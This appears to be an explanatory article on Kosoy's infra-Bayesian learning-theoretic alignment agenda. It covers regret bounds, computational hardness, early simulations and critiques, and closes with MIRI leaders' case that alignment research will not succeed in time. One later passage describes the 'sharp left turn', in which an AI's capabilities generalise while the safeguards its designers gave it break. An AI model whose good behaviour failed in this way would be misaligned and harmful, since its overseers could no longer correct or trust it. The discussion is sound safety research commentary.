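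Newcomb's problem fits the same pattern. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to also take a second box containing $1,000. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the prediction open while ruling out every case in which the predictor is wrong. The worst remaining case is $1 million for a player who takes only the closed box and $1,000 for a player who takes both, so a player following the maximin rule takes only the closed box.

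Kosoy and Appel originally excluded the wrong predictions by attaching an infinite reward to them, so that Murphy would never choose them. A critic complained that this trick only gave back the answer they had put in. Kosoy replied that a newer formulation doesn't need the infinite reward, and that the important test is whether an agent can learn to do well. An ordinary learning agent can reach the best reward in the original Newcomb problem but can fail to do so in repeated games of this kind. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches the best reward if the outcome never depends on what the agent would do in situations that cannot arise. Kosoy leaned toward accepting that limit, because a learner has to discard a hypothesis once it sees something the hypothesis rules out.

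### A bound with a short proof

Kosoy has a toy model in which infra-Bayesian learning is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Chance plays no part in it. Each hypothesis h is a vector in a space of dimension d. When the agent pulls arm a, it sees an outcome o and receives a reward r(a, o), where it knows the function r in advance. The outcome is possible under h if it satisfies an equation F(a, o, h) = 0 that is linear in h. Several outcomes may satisfy the equation, and Murphy chooses among them. The hypothesis therefore promises

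V(h) = max over arms a of min { r(a, o) : F(a, o, h) = 0 }

In each round, the agent takes h′, the hypothesis with the highest promised reward V(h′) among those it has not yet ruled out, and pulls the arm that is best under h′. A round is a mistake if its reward is lower than V(h*), the promised reward of the true hypothesis h*.

If the agent receives at least V(h′), it has made no mistake. The true hypothesis h* has not been ruled out, and h′ had the highest value of those remaining, so V(h*) cannot be greater than V(h′).

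V(h′) is the lowest reward among the outcomes that h′ allows for that arm. If the agent receives less than this, h′ does not allow the outcome, and the agent can discard h′. The agent also learns a linear equation that the true hypothesis satisfies and h′ does not. Every surviving hypothesis satisfies this equation, so the surviving hypotheses lie in a space with at least one fewer dimension.

A space of dimension d can lose a dimension at most d times, so the agent makes at most d mistakes. If d is 3 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most 3 coins, however long the game lasts. The agent only needs to be optimistic about the hypotheses and learn whenever its reward is lower than it expected. It can do this without discovering how Murphy chooses.

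The result depends on the equations. In a second toy model, arms and hypotheses are points on a sphere, and a hypothesis gives only a lower limit on the reward, which is highest for the arm at the same point as the hypothesis. Murphy can pay 1 − ε for almost every arm, where 1 is the reward that the true hypothesis promises. Each pull then rules out only the hypotheses close to the arm the agent tried. To guarantee an average regret below ε, the agent needs a number of rounds on the order of

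(1/ε)^(d/2)

where d is now the dimension of the sphere's surface. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10, that means billions of rounds. The agent loses little in each of them, but it can't reliably find the better arm any faster. Kosoy drew the lesson that equalities are much easier to learn than inequalities.

### From forecasts to rates of learning

The work behind these bounds began with prediction. Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) considers a forecaster with a countable list of incomplete models, each a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. One model might require each odd-numbered bit to copy the even-numbered bit before it, but leave the even-numbered bits unrestricted. Another might require each of three possible readings to always have a probability of at least 0.1. That would fit any process seen through a sensor that produces a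 random reading 30 percent of the time.

Kosoy proved that a single forecaster's forecasts can converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the real process satisfies, even if the process reacts to the forecasts. The method is a prediction market adapted from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and others at MIRI had developed to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Imaginary gamblers bet against the forecaster, which sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group cannot profit. For each incomplete model, some gamblers make bets that would reliably win if the model were true and the forecasts kept violating it. Since no gambler can win without limit, the violations must fade.

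Learning the rule about copied bits is not trivial for a conventional Bayesian. Matolcsi asked whether Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor behind AIXI, would learn a similar rule in which every even-numbered bit has the same value and the others are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved in 2011 that it would. When Matolcsi wrote, it was still unknown whether Solomonoff induction would learn the pattern if the even-numbered bits only usually had that value, independently of everything else.

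The 2017 theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover actions. Matolcsi gives an elementary argument that infra-Bayesian agents can also learn to act in bandit problems. The agent usually pulls the arm with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Murphy may make a bad arm look good for a while, but only by giving high rewards when the agent pulls it. Whatever Murphy does, the arm with the best guarantee keeps an average near that guarantee, so the agent's average cannot stay below it. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy had also proved that agents can learn in worlds with a finite number of hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other despite Murphy. Neither result shows how long the learning takes.

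Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), supplies a rate for a class of bandits with chance outcomes. As in the toy model, linear equations define what a hypothesis allows, but they now apply to probabilities. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(W × T)

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. R and s have no counterpart in the ordinary theory. R measures how well conditioned the equations are, and s is the sine of the angle at which the allowed distributions meet the edge of the set of all distributions. When the angle is shallow, a distribution that almost satisfies the equations can be far from any that satisfies them exactly, and the bound rises. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, so it is useful even when the agent could never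 try each arm.

If the game becomes four times as long, this upper bound only doubles. Kosoy's journal version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. She regarded the work as a test, on a toy model, of whether infra-Bayesian learning would need impossible amounts of data. For hypotheses of this form, it does not.

### When regret grows more slowly than time

In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Learning Theory, Appel and Kosoy ask which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. They call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps regret over T rounds below a constant times T^p, for some p less than 1. Regret per round then shrinks at least as fast as T^(p−1).

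For ordinary hypotheses, Dylan Foster and colleagues had found that one number, the decision-estimation coefficient, comes close to determining how much regret is unavoidable. In each round a good agent should either earn a lot or learn a lot, and the coefficient measures how badly it can be forced to fail at both. Appel and Kosoy's version for credal sets is

dec_ε(H, F) = min over p, max over w, of E[V(M) − f_F(a)]

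subject to E[D²(F(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²

F is the agent's current forecast, and p is the random mix of arms it chooses. The weights w are assigned to hypotheses M in the class H and add up to at most 1. The first line is how much more reward those hypotheses predict than the agent expects to receive. The second line restricts the comparison to hypotheses that the agent's choices would hardly distinguish from its forecast. D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

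The arrow indicates that, unlike in the ordinary theory, Appel and Kosoy count only how far the forecast lies outside a hypothesis's credal set. If the forecast is inside the set, the distance is zero no matter how large the set is, because a vague hypothesis is compatible with a precise forecast.

They prove that an agent can keep its regret below

2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here dec_ε(H) is the coefficient for the least favorable forecast, β limits the total error of the agent's forecasts, α limits their total overoptimism, and δ is the chance that these limits fail.

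The forecasts again come from a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts fall outside it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor's wealth can exceed that total. For a finite class with |H| hypotheses, β is therefore at most ln(2|H|/δ). With a million hypotheses and a 1 percent chance of failure (δ = 0.01), the bound is about 19, however long the game lasts.

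Preventing overoptimism requires one more bettor, a pessimistic one that wins whenever rewards fall below the market's forecast. Suppose a true hypothesis sets a lower bound of 0.7 on an arm's reward, the reward is always 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it. The pessimistic bettor does bet against it, and takes the market's money until the forecast comes down.

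Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret. The following cases, which leave out constants, logarithms and the forecasting term, show a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

| How fast the coefficient shrinks | Regret an agent can achieve | Regret no agent can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | theorem does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

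In the middle row, the best achievable regret for a game of 10,000 rounds is between 100 and 1,000. Although that range is wide, the limits still show which classes are learnable. An agent can learn a class if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the forecasting errors grow more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no agent can learn the class.

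For the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, the new method replaces Z² with Z, which matches the ordinary theory. The other application is to environments with S states and A actions, where the agent plays T episodes of H steps each and Murphy influences every transition. The regret is at most about

H × √(S³ × A × T)

when the total reward in an episode is suitably limited. Tian and colleagues' earlier bound grows as T^(2/3). The new one grows more slowly with time but faster with the number of states, so it is better only in long games. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it overtakes the old one after about S⁷ × A episodes, which is 20 million for 10 states and 2 actions.

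These theorems concern how much experience an agent needs, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses computing time separately. Still, the 2025 results answer one serious doubt about the program. Kosoy and Appel had included an opponent in every hypothesis, which might have made learning hopelessly slow, but it did not do so for the classes they studied.

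### Doubts about the worst case

Many readers find the maximin rule too pessimistic. One objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and he doesn't plan around that. Kosoy answered that the theory assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She explained that an infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, one of which can set an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and that the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly.

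Another reader imagined a sequence in which every second bit comes from an agent that seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A sensible gambler might place a small bet on 1, but someone who treats those bits as completely unpredictable would never bet. Appel replied that the class should contain hypotheses of both kinds, so that the agent would bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

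Both replies depend on the agent having the right additional hypotheses, which is where Matolcsi's criticism begins. He found that infra-Bayesian theory does improve on classical theory in some cases. For example, an agent might observe a sequence with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square greater than 1, and a 0 elsewhere. It loses a coin for each 1 and another for each careless action. A classical agent whose hypotheses are all simple machines with hidden states may act carelessly whenever it sees this sequence, because the sequence is extremely unlikely under every hypothesis.

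An infra-Bayesian agent can do better without knowing the exact rule. For example, its hypothesis might be that positions divisible by 4 or 9 always contain a 0. Under this hypothesis, Murphy can cost a careful agent at most 0.67 coins per round, by putting a 1 everywhere else. If the agent is careless on the true sequence, Murphy can produce that sequence and cost it 0.61 coins per round for the 1s and another coin for the carelessness. This total is more than 0.67, so a low-regret agent cannot have this weakness.

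The protection disappears when the environment is much more favorable than the agent's hypotheses guarantee. If a hypothesis guarantees 500 coins and good luck brings in 800, the agent can throw away 300 and still have no regret. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, the regret bound no longer gives it any reason to avoid the stove.

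Kosoy first replied that the agent might touch the stove to explore, as every learner sometimes must. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored and had been burned many times. Kosoy then agreed that the bound does not forbid touching the stove, but thought that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She tried to state a stronger requirement that would exclude the behavior, but soon withdrew it. Two hypotheses can both be true when one is a more detailed version of the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with sufficiently rich hypotheses may never be justified in treating the question of whether to touch the stove as settled.

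Matolcsi thinks it wouldn't help to add hypotheses that the stove burns and that everything else does at most a certain amount of harm on average, because the average has to be taken over some period. Longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually refute any hypothesis about a fixed period. A hypothesis about the agent's whole lifetime might be impossible to test in time. For example, to check whether stoves burn people for half their lives and then turn things to gold, an agent would have to spend half its life touching stoves.

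He also describes an agent whose observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if it takes an action that lowers its reward for a while, a large reward will follow. The reward never comes, but a new message appears with an apology and a bigger promise. If the agent's prior is odd enough, even the policy that is optimal under that prior can obey such messages for a substantial part of the agent's life. An infra-Bayesian agent has the same weakness. A prior that favors simple hypotheses might remove the weakness, but it might also remove it for an ordinary Bayesian agent.

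Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of the theory alongside the technical post in February 2023. He had expected the long mathematical texts to contain solutions, but found mainly definitions and conjectures, with very few useful properties that Kosoy could prove for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. This did not surprise him, since essentially two people had worked on hard problems for a few years. Still, he advised newcomers to try the problems themselves before learning the formalism. He rated the theory's treatment of Newcomb-like problems highly, but called infra-Bayesian physicalism a failed framework because of the monotonicity principle.

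Some of this is now out of date, because the thesis, its journal version and the paper with Appel all came later, and Kosoy's 2024 revision removed the monotonicity requirement. Matolcsi suspected that the hypotheses would have to be unrealistically detailed to prevent failures like the one with the stove, and that doubt still stands. Kosoy expects that a prior both rich and tractable exists, partly because simple deep learning algorithms have turned out to be powerful in many domains. The regret bounds don't settle this disagreement, because each is proved for a given class of hypotheses.

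Matolcsi also questioned whether the theory of an ideal agent would help with the first dangerous AI, which he expected to be a collection of messy heuristics. He wrote that Napoleon had goals and beliefs, but that a better theory of optimization would not have helped Napoleon's schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. Answering this objection would take evidence that real systems come close enough to the ideal for the theorems to apply, which better regret bounds would not provide.

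### Traps and the choice of reward

The theorems about learning to act all rely on assumptions that rule out traps. In a bandit problem, earlier pulls do not affect what the arms can do later. In Appel and Kosoy's environments with states, everything resets at the end of an episode. The result for worlds with hidden states requires that the agent can always return to where it was. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses include ordinary ones, as credal sets with a single member, so an infra-Bayesian agent fails in the game with two opposite fatal moves just as any other agent does.

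Kosoy treats traps as a separate problem, and in 2023 Matolcsi described her plans for solving it as unexplored ideas. He considered the problem the most serious flaw in AIXI as a model of a real agent. Depending on its prior, AIXI may repeat one action forever because it assigns a high probability to all the others being deadly, or it may try actions it wrongly predicts are safe and soon destroy itself. The lack of a solution is especially important for alignment because the disaster Kosoy wants to prevent is itself irreversible.

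The theorems also don't cover alignment, because they all assume the agent knows its reward function from the start. The agent may be uncertain about what will happen, but it knows how good each outcome would be. In Kosoy's proposal, the AI has to infer what is good from the behavior of an imperfect human user. A regret bound for that task would have to treat the user's values as unknown and limit the loss as the user would judge it. No such bound exists, even for worlds without traps.

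## Whether the theory can be computed

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses, but it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to compute its actions. The proof for Kosoy's first toy model, for example, assumes that the agent can always find the most promising hypothesis it has not ruled out. Suppose each hypothesis is a list of 100 zeros and ones. The agent will make at most 100 mistakes, but if it has to check every list to find the most promising one, a computer that checks a billion lists a second will need about 40 trillion years to choose its first move.

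An alignment proof is useful only if it covers the program that engineers run. If the algorithm in the proof is too slow, they will have to run a faster approximation, and the guarantee may not apply to it.

Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which they call polynomial time. For a learner this is too weak. It could put off an expensive computation until the game had lasted so long that the computation was short by comparison. Its regret per round would still fall to zero in the end, after an absurdly long period of bad play. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* closes this loophole by also requiring that regret stay below

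(a polynomial in the size of the problem) × T^(1−α)

for some fixed α greater than zero.

### Planning when mistakes are permanent

When traps make regret bounds impossible, an agent can still look for the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward according to the agent's beliefs. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy asked whether a computer could find this policy. If there are no traps and the agent is considering only a few small environments, it can use posterior sampling. It picks one of those environments at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were in that environment, updates on what happens and picks again. This takes polynomial time and approaches Bayes-optimal performance in the long run. If there are traps, an agent using this method will almost certainly fall into one eventually.

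The answer she received was that the version of the problem with traps is NP-hard, even if every hypothesis is deterministic. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve thousands of well-known problems that have no known fast general method, and most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

Even when each hypothesis is trivial by itself, planning can be hard because the agent must plan for all of them before learning anything. For example, an agent must set 50 switches, one after another, and can never change them. Each of its 200 hypotheses names three switches and a position for each, and predicts that the agent will receive a coin every round forever if at least one of the three is in the named position, and nothing otherwise. If the agent could reset the switches, it would satisfy one hypothesis at a time and start earning within 200 attempts.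 Since it can't, its best plan is to satisfy as many hypotheses as possible at once, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

The hardness result also means that an efficient algorithm cannot guarantee an error much smaller than one divided by the number of hypotheses. In the example, missing a single hypothesis loses 1/200 of the expected reward, so an algorithm that always came closer than that to the best plan could determine whether any setting satisfies all 200.

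In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests looking for the best feasible approximation, as theorists have done for other NP-hard problems. She also suggests starting the agent with some actions that it knows to be safe. By exploring those, it may learn that other actions are safe, then explore those in turn. With a rich set of hypotheses, however, the agent could become fairly sure, but not certain, that a new action was safe. A third idea is an agent that experiments on computations as well as on the world. Running a program seldom does permanent harm, so the agent could learn about planning by trial and error before it acted.

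### The search for a rich and tractable prior

Apart from the problem of traps, the agent needs a prior that a computer can work with. Putting a time limit on the programs that AIXI considers makes the agent computable, but it typically remains far too slow. Learning theorists have efficient algorithms for some simpler priors, such as those over environments with few states, but these priors usually do not favor simple hypotheses. They are also far too limited, since a room with 100 objects, each in one of 10 conditions, has 10^100 states.

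Kosoy wants a "frugal universal prior". It should favor hypotheses with short descriptions and be rich enough to include sophisticated models of the world. A computer should be able to find a good policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time. If there are no traps, there should also be an efficient learner with a good regret bound.

Her main idea is to exploit the way the world divides into parts. If the 100 objects do not affect one another, an agent can plan for each separately without listing the 10^100 combinations. One of her candidate languages for hypotheses has two operations. One combines parts that do not interact, and the other stacks slow processes on top of fast ones. A computer can find the best policy for any hypothesis in this language in time polynomial in the length of its description. Two operations are few for describing a world in which most things interact, and in 2023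 she still listed adding more as future work, along with regret bounds for learning such hypotheses.

Another candidate was a logic built on infra-Bayesian hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a paper written during a training program for alignment researchers, describes several attempts to give the logic's formulas a consistent meaning, none of which worked. Studying deep learning might also reveal a suitable prior, but Kosoy gives it lower priority, partly because many academics work on it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable. Kosoy hopes that CORAL's work on worlds built out of parts will show how learners can use exponentially less data and computing time.

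### An efficient learner for round sets

In 2023 Kosoy listed the computing time of her bandit learners as an open question. She and Vinayak Pathak, her colleague at CORAL, answered part of it in October 2026 in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The paper cites Kosoy's 2018 statement of the agenda as its motivation. The British government's research agency ARIA and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving funded the work. The hardness results and a first algorithm, whose regret grows as T^(2/3), are mostly Kosoy and Pathak's own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved the rate to √T.

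One can picture the arms in their setting as settings of several dials, and the outcomes as readings on several gauges. The possible settings x form a ball, as do the possible readings y, and the reward is a known linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations

Cy + Bx + d = 0

that the average reading must satisfy. The equations may tie some gauges to the dials and leave others free, and an adversary controls whatever they leave free.

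The learner summarizes the combinations of settings and readings it has seen as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. It scores each arm by the worst reading that could follow, but adds a bonus to readings far outside the ellipsoid, which makes it optimistic about arms it knows little about. It plays the arm with the best score until the average reading strays too far from the ellipsoid, then stretches the ellipsoid to include that average and chooses again. Each stretch increases the volume by at least 40 percent, and the volume is limited, so the learner rarely has to choose an arm.

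Choosing an arm is the difficult step, because the learner has to find the best arm against the worst reading. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the search for the worst reading as a maximization, so the whole problem becomes a single maximization with six quadratic constraints, however many dials and gauges there are. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve such problems approximately in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the approximation adds at most one coin to the regret over the whole game, so in this case the guarantee still holds when the ideal algorithm is replaced by one that a computer can run.

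The result depends heavily on the balls being round. One quadratic constraint describes a ball, whereas a shape with many flat faces needs a constraint for each face.

| Setting | Efficient learner with low regret? |
|---|---|
| Arms and outcomes both form balls | Yes |
| Outcomes form a simplex, arms a ball | No |
| Arms form a simplex, outcomes a ball | Yes |
| Arms form a general shape with flat faces, such as a cube | No |
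| The arm can change how the equations weigh each reading | No |
| A special family in which planning is easy | No |

The first three negative answers assume that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in the class NP, and the last rests on a similar assumption. The simplex matters because it is the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* proves a regret bound that covers equations whose weights depend on the arm, so in that case a learner can need an impractical amount of computing even though it needs only a reasonable amount of data.

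For the cube, the proof starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which the best arm is a corner of the cube. Each coordinate of the corner is +1 or −1, which assigns one point of the network to a group, and the arm's guaranteed reward rises with the number of links between the groups. Finding the best arm therefore solves MAX-CUT. Anyone who knows the hypothesis can use a low-regret learner to find that arm, by simulating a game against the learner and seeing which arms it settles on.

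The last row of the table is a case where an efficient planner is not enough to give an efficient learner. The hidden truth is a group of k points and the best arm is that group, so planning is trivial for an agent that knows the truth. But the adversary can answer every move by showing the same network, which is consistent with every group of k points that are all linked to one another. To keep its regret low, the learner has to find such a group, which is NP-hard.

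Hardness results of this kind concern worst-case instances, and engineers routinely solve many practical instances of NP-hard problems. But Kosoy wants guarantees that hold for every hypothesis, and these results rule out such guarantees.

Even the positive result is a long way from practical use. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound grows as

(1 + 1/S)² × (1 + m + n) × n × √T

when the reward changes by at most one coin per unit change in the reading. Here m and n are the dimensions of the arms and outcomes, and S measures how steeply the equations meet the edge of the outcome ball. The constants are large. Suppose that m and n are both 2, S has its most favorable value of 1, and rewards depend only on the outcome and lie between −1 and 1. After a million rounds, the full formula gives a ceiling of about 260 million coins, although no agent could lose more than 2 million. The ceiling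 says nothing useful until the game has lasted more than 200 billion rounds. Proofs often give loose constants, and the algorithm may do much better than this, but the paper contains no experiments. Like other bandit problems, the setting also leaves out traps.

### The first simulations

Fourteen participants in SPAR, a research mentoring program, and their mentor Paul Rapoport wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They reported the results in May 2026 in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. To check the code, they first gave the agent a single precise belief and ran it on four ordinary slot-machine games. As expected, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

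In the next game, the agent knew that arm 1 would pay with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change every round. Following the maximin rule, it always pulled arm 2. At worst, this earns on average 0.3 fewer coins per round than the better arm, while always pulling arm 1 can earn 0.5 fewer. The simulation ran each agent once, and the Bayesian agents it was compared with started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The researchers note that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed combinations equally likely would also have chosen arm 2.

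They also ran 1,000 episodes of Newcomb's problem at each of several levels of predictor accuracy, with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It correctly took only the closed box when the accuracy was above 55 percent, where the two choices have the same expected payoff.

The most informative experiment used two arms that paid with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, but not "safe" ones, the arm that paid more often also had a small chance of costing 1,000 coins. All the agents knew these rules but not which arm was which. The Bayesian agents also began with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and planned for the worse case.

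| Risky worlds | Agent | Its initial probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Other Bayesian agents used Thompson sampling, a form of posterior sampling, which helped only slightly when the initial probability was badly wrong. The researchers do not give the number of runs, but every catastrophe rate they report is a multiple of half a percent, which would be consistent with 200 runs. The scores also imply that each game lasted 100 rounds and that the bad arm cost 1,000 coins about 1 percent of the time.

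With those numbers, avoiding the arm that gives a reward more often is the better choice on a single pull whenever the chance of a risky world is above 4 percent, so a Bayesian agent that began at 50 percent would also have been cautious. The infra-Bayesian agent did much better only than an agent that was almost certain of something false. Its caution is an advantage if nobody can estimate the risk, but where risky worlds were rare, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian. The experiment also does not address irreversible harm, because the "trap" was only a large loss, after which the game continued as before.

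These simulations illustrate the theory more than they test it. The theory is mainly meant to show that an agent can learn in a world that none of its hypotheses fully describes. The agent had an incomplete hypothesis in the game with changing probabilities, but it learned nothing there. It did learn in the game with risky worlds, where one of its hypotheses described the world exactly. A test would have to show the agent learning with only incomplete hypotheses, and compare it with existing methods for planning against the worst case, which the researchers discuss but did not run. They also acknowledge that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows in proportion to time, not more slowly as the theorems predict.

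## MIRI leaders' published case that alignment research will not succeed in time

Between 2020 and 2026, MIRI's leaders went from giving up on one of their own projects to saying that no alignment research would succeed in time. Their reasons changed, and not all of them apply to a mathematical program like Kosoy's.

### From one project to the whole field

In December 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI was giving up on its engineering-heavy 2017 project and looking for plans that "may yet have a shot at working". MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) attributed the change to slower progress than expected and announced a search for approaches with better odds of solving the alignment problem. MIRI later gave a broader account in the history on its website, writing that its leadership became pessimistic in 2020 about whether its existing research, or the field's, would produce useful results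 in time.

By late 2021, Yudkowsky was calling the whole situation "incredibly grim". In the same passage, which MIRI later quoted, he wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone." He thought people could hope for a miracle that broke some part of his model of the world, and could prepare to make use of it. On April 1, 2022, he announced a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fools' joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) quotes the announcement's opening claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

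Yudkowsky's fullest argument from that period is *AGI Ruin* (2022). He asked only for any strategy with a significant chance of leaving survivors, which is much less than the proof Kosoy wants, and he thought even this was too difficult. But he denied that alignment was impossible in principle. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

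He compared the missing ideas to a small change in how engineers build neural networks. For years they commonly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training passes corrections backward through the network's layers, and each sigmoid multiplies the correction by its slope. Ignoring the effect of the network's weights, ten layers shrink the correction at least a millionfold, so the early layers hardly learn. The replacement, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the correction. The field took decades to adopt this idea, even though it can be explained in a minute. A solution to alignment could be just as simple and still come too late.

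Soares was pessimistic for a different reason. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he wrote that almost nobody seemed to be working on the central technical challenges, such as how to aim a powerful AI at any goal at all, which he thought was harder than choosing the goal. He said it was "flatly false" that he thought alignment was extraordinarily hard on a technical level. He considered it a normal scientific problem, though people would probably have to master general intelligence before they had spent much time working with it.

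### From research to a call for a halt

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made pessimism about alignment research part of the organization's strategy in a January 2024 update. He wrote that humanity's understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems seemed "vastly lower" than the task was likely to require, and that neither MIRI nor anyone else had made much progress relative to what was needed. He thought most researchers were working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or approaching the problem in ways that assumed those difficulties away.

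Bourgon explained that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to stop. This changed because its hope of a timely technical solution fell, and because the public and policymakers took its warnings more seriously than it had expected. He said the new plan, policy work, still seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

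At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, which MIRI (2025) repeated in a fundraising appeal, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Superintelligence here means AI that substantially surpasses humans in everything that matters strategically. A mature theory of agents would go beyond the present understanding, so a person could accept the claim and still put all their hope in Kosoy's agenda.

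In 2026, MIRI stated on its home page that extinction was the most likely outcome if anyone built superintelligence soon with methods resembling today's. It added that recent advances had dramatically shortened estimates of when superintelligence would arrive, while progress on safety, alignment and control had "failed to keep up". It called for a worldwide moratorium for as long as necessary. Elsewhere on the site it said that AI development should stop until the alignment problem was solved, so it still treated a solution as possible. In the autumn, Aaron Scher, a researcher on MIRI's governance team, wrote a statement on the extinction threat that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

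### Which premises count against a theory

No single text lays out the whole argument, but its premises recur from one statement to the next.

| Premise | Does it count against a theoretical program? |
|---|---|
| Smarter-than-human AI may arrive within years | Yes, and heavily, because theory has many stages to go through |
| Understanding is far below what the task needs | Yes, though raising it is the program's purpose |
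| Nobody understands current AI systems well enough to steer them reliably | Not directly; the target is present-day neural networks |
| Most researchers avoid the central difficulties | Only if the theory assumes those difficulties away |
| Progress has been too slow | Yes, if the past pace is a guide |
| The first serious failure may kill everyone | Yes, if the theory needs tests to correct it |

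The leaders' view of the time available has been fairly stable. In 2024 Bourgon saw a real possibility that human-level general AI was only a few years away, and thought it was no longer likely to be 30 or more years away. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Soares and Yudkowsky, were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human in the next year or two. They would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* gives much the same range.

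If this premise is right, Kosoy's plan could fail for that reason alone. She expected to have multiple decades, and in 2026 she and her colleagues were still working on the foundations, the first of several stages. Even if the plan contained no conceptual mistakes, they might not finish the remaining stages in ten years.

The premise about slow progress is harder to assess because it assumes past rates will continue, and AI itself may change them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the regret bound in Kosoy and Pathak's paper of October 2026, and AI can speed up proving theorems from a clear specification. However, the same abilities also bring dangerous AI closer, so they would help Kosoy's program overall only if they sped up the theory more than they shortened the time left. Choosing the right definitions may also be slower work than proving theorems.

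Soares discussed the charge that alignment research avoids the central difficulties in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He judged a range of research proposals against what he called the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work across many fields while the good behavior its designers gave it does not carry over equally well. Many safeguards that worked before the turn would then break. He thought the larger field was neglecting this problem, although he also mentioned some research he thought had some promise.

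In that review, Soares names Kosoy as one of several MIRI researchers and associates about whom he would be "especially cursory". He also presents the document as a summary of his high-level views, not a full argument. It therefore carries little weight as a judgment of the learning-theoretic agenda. Bourgon's 2024 update and MIRI's 2024 and 2025 appeals to donors do not mention the agenda. They describe the field's progress as too slow without giving a separate reason for thinking so about Kosoy's work.

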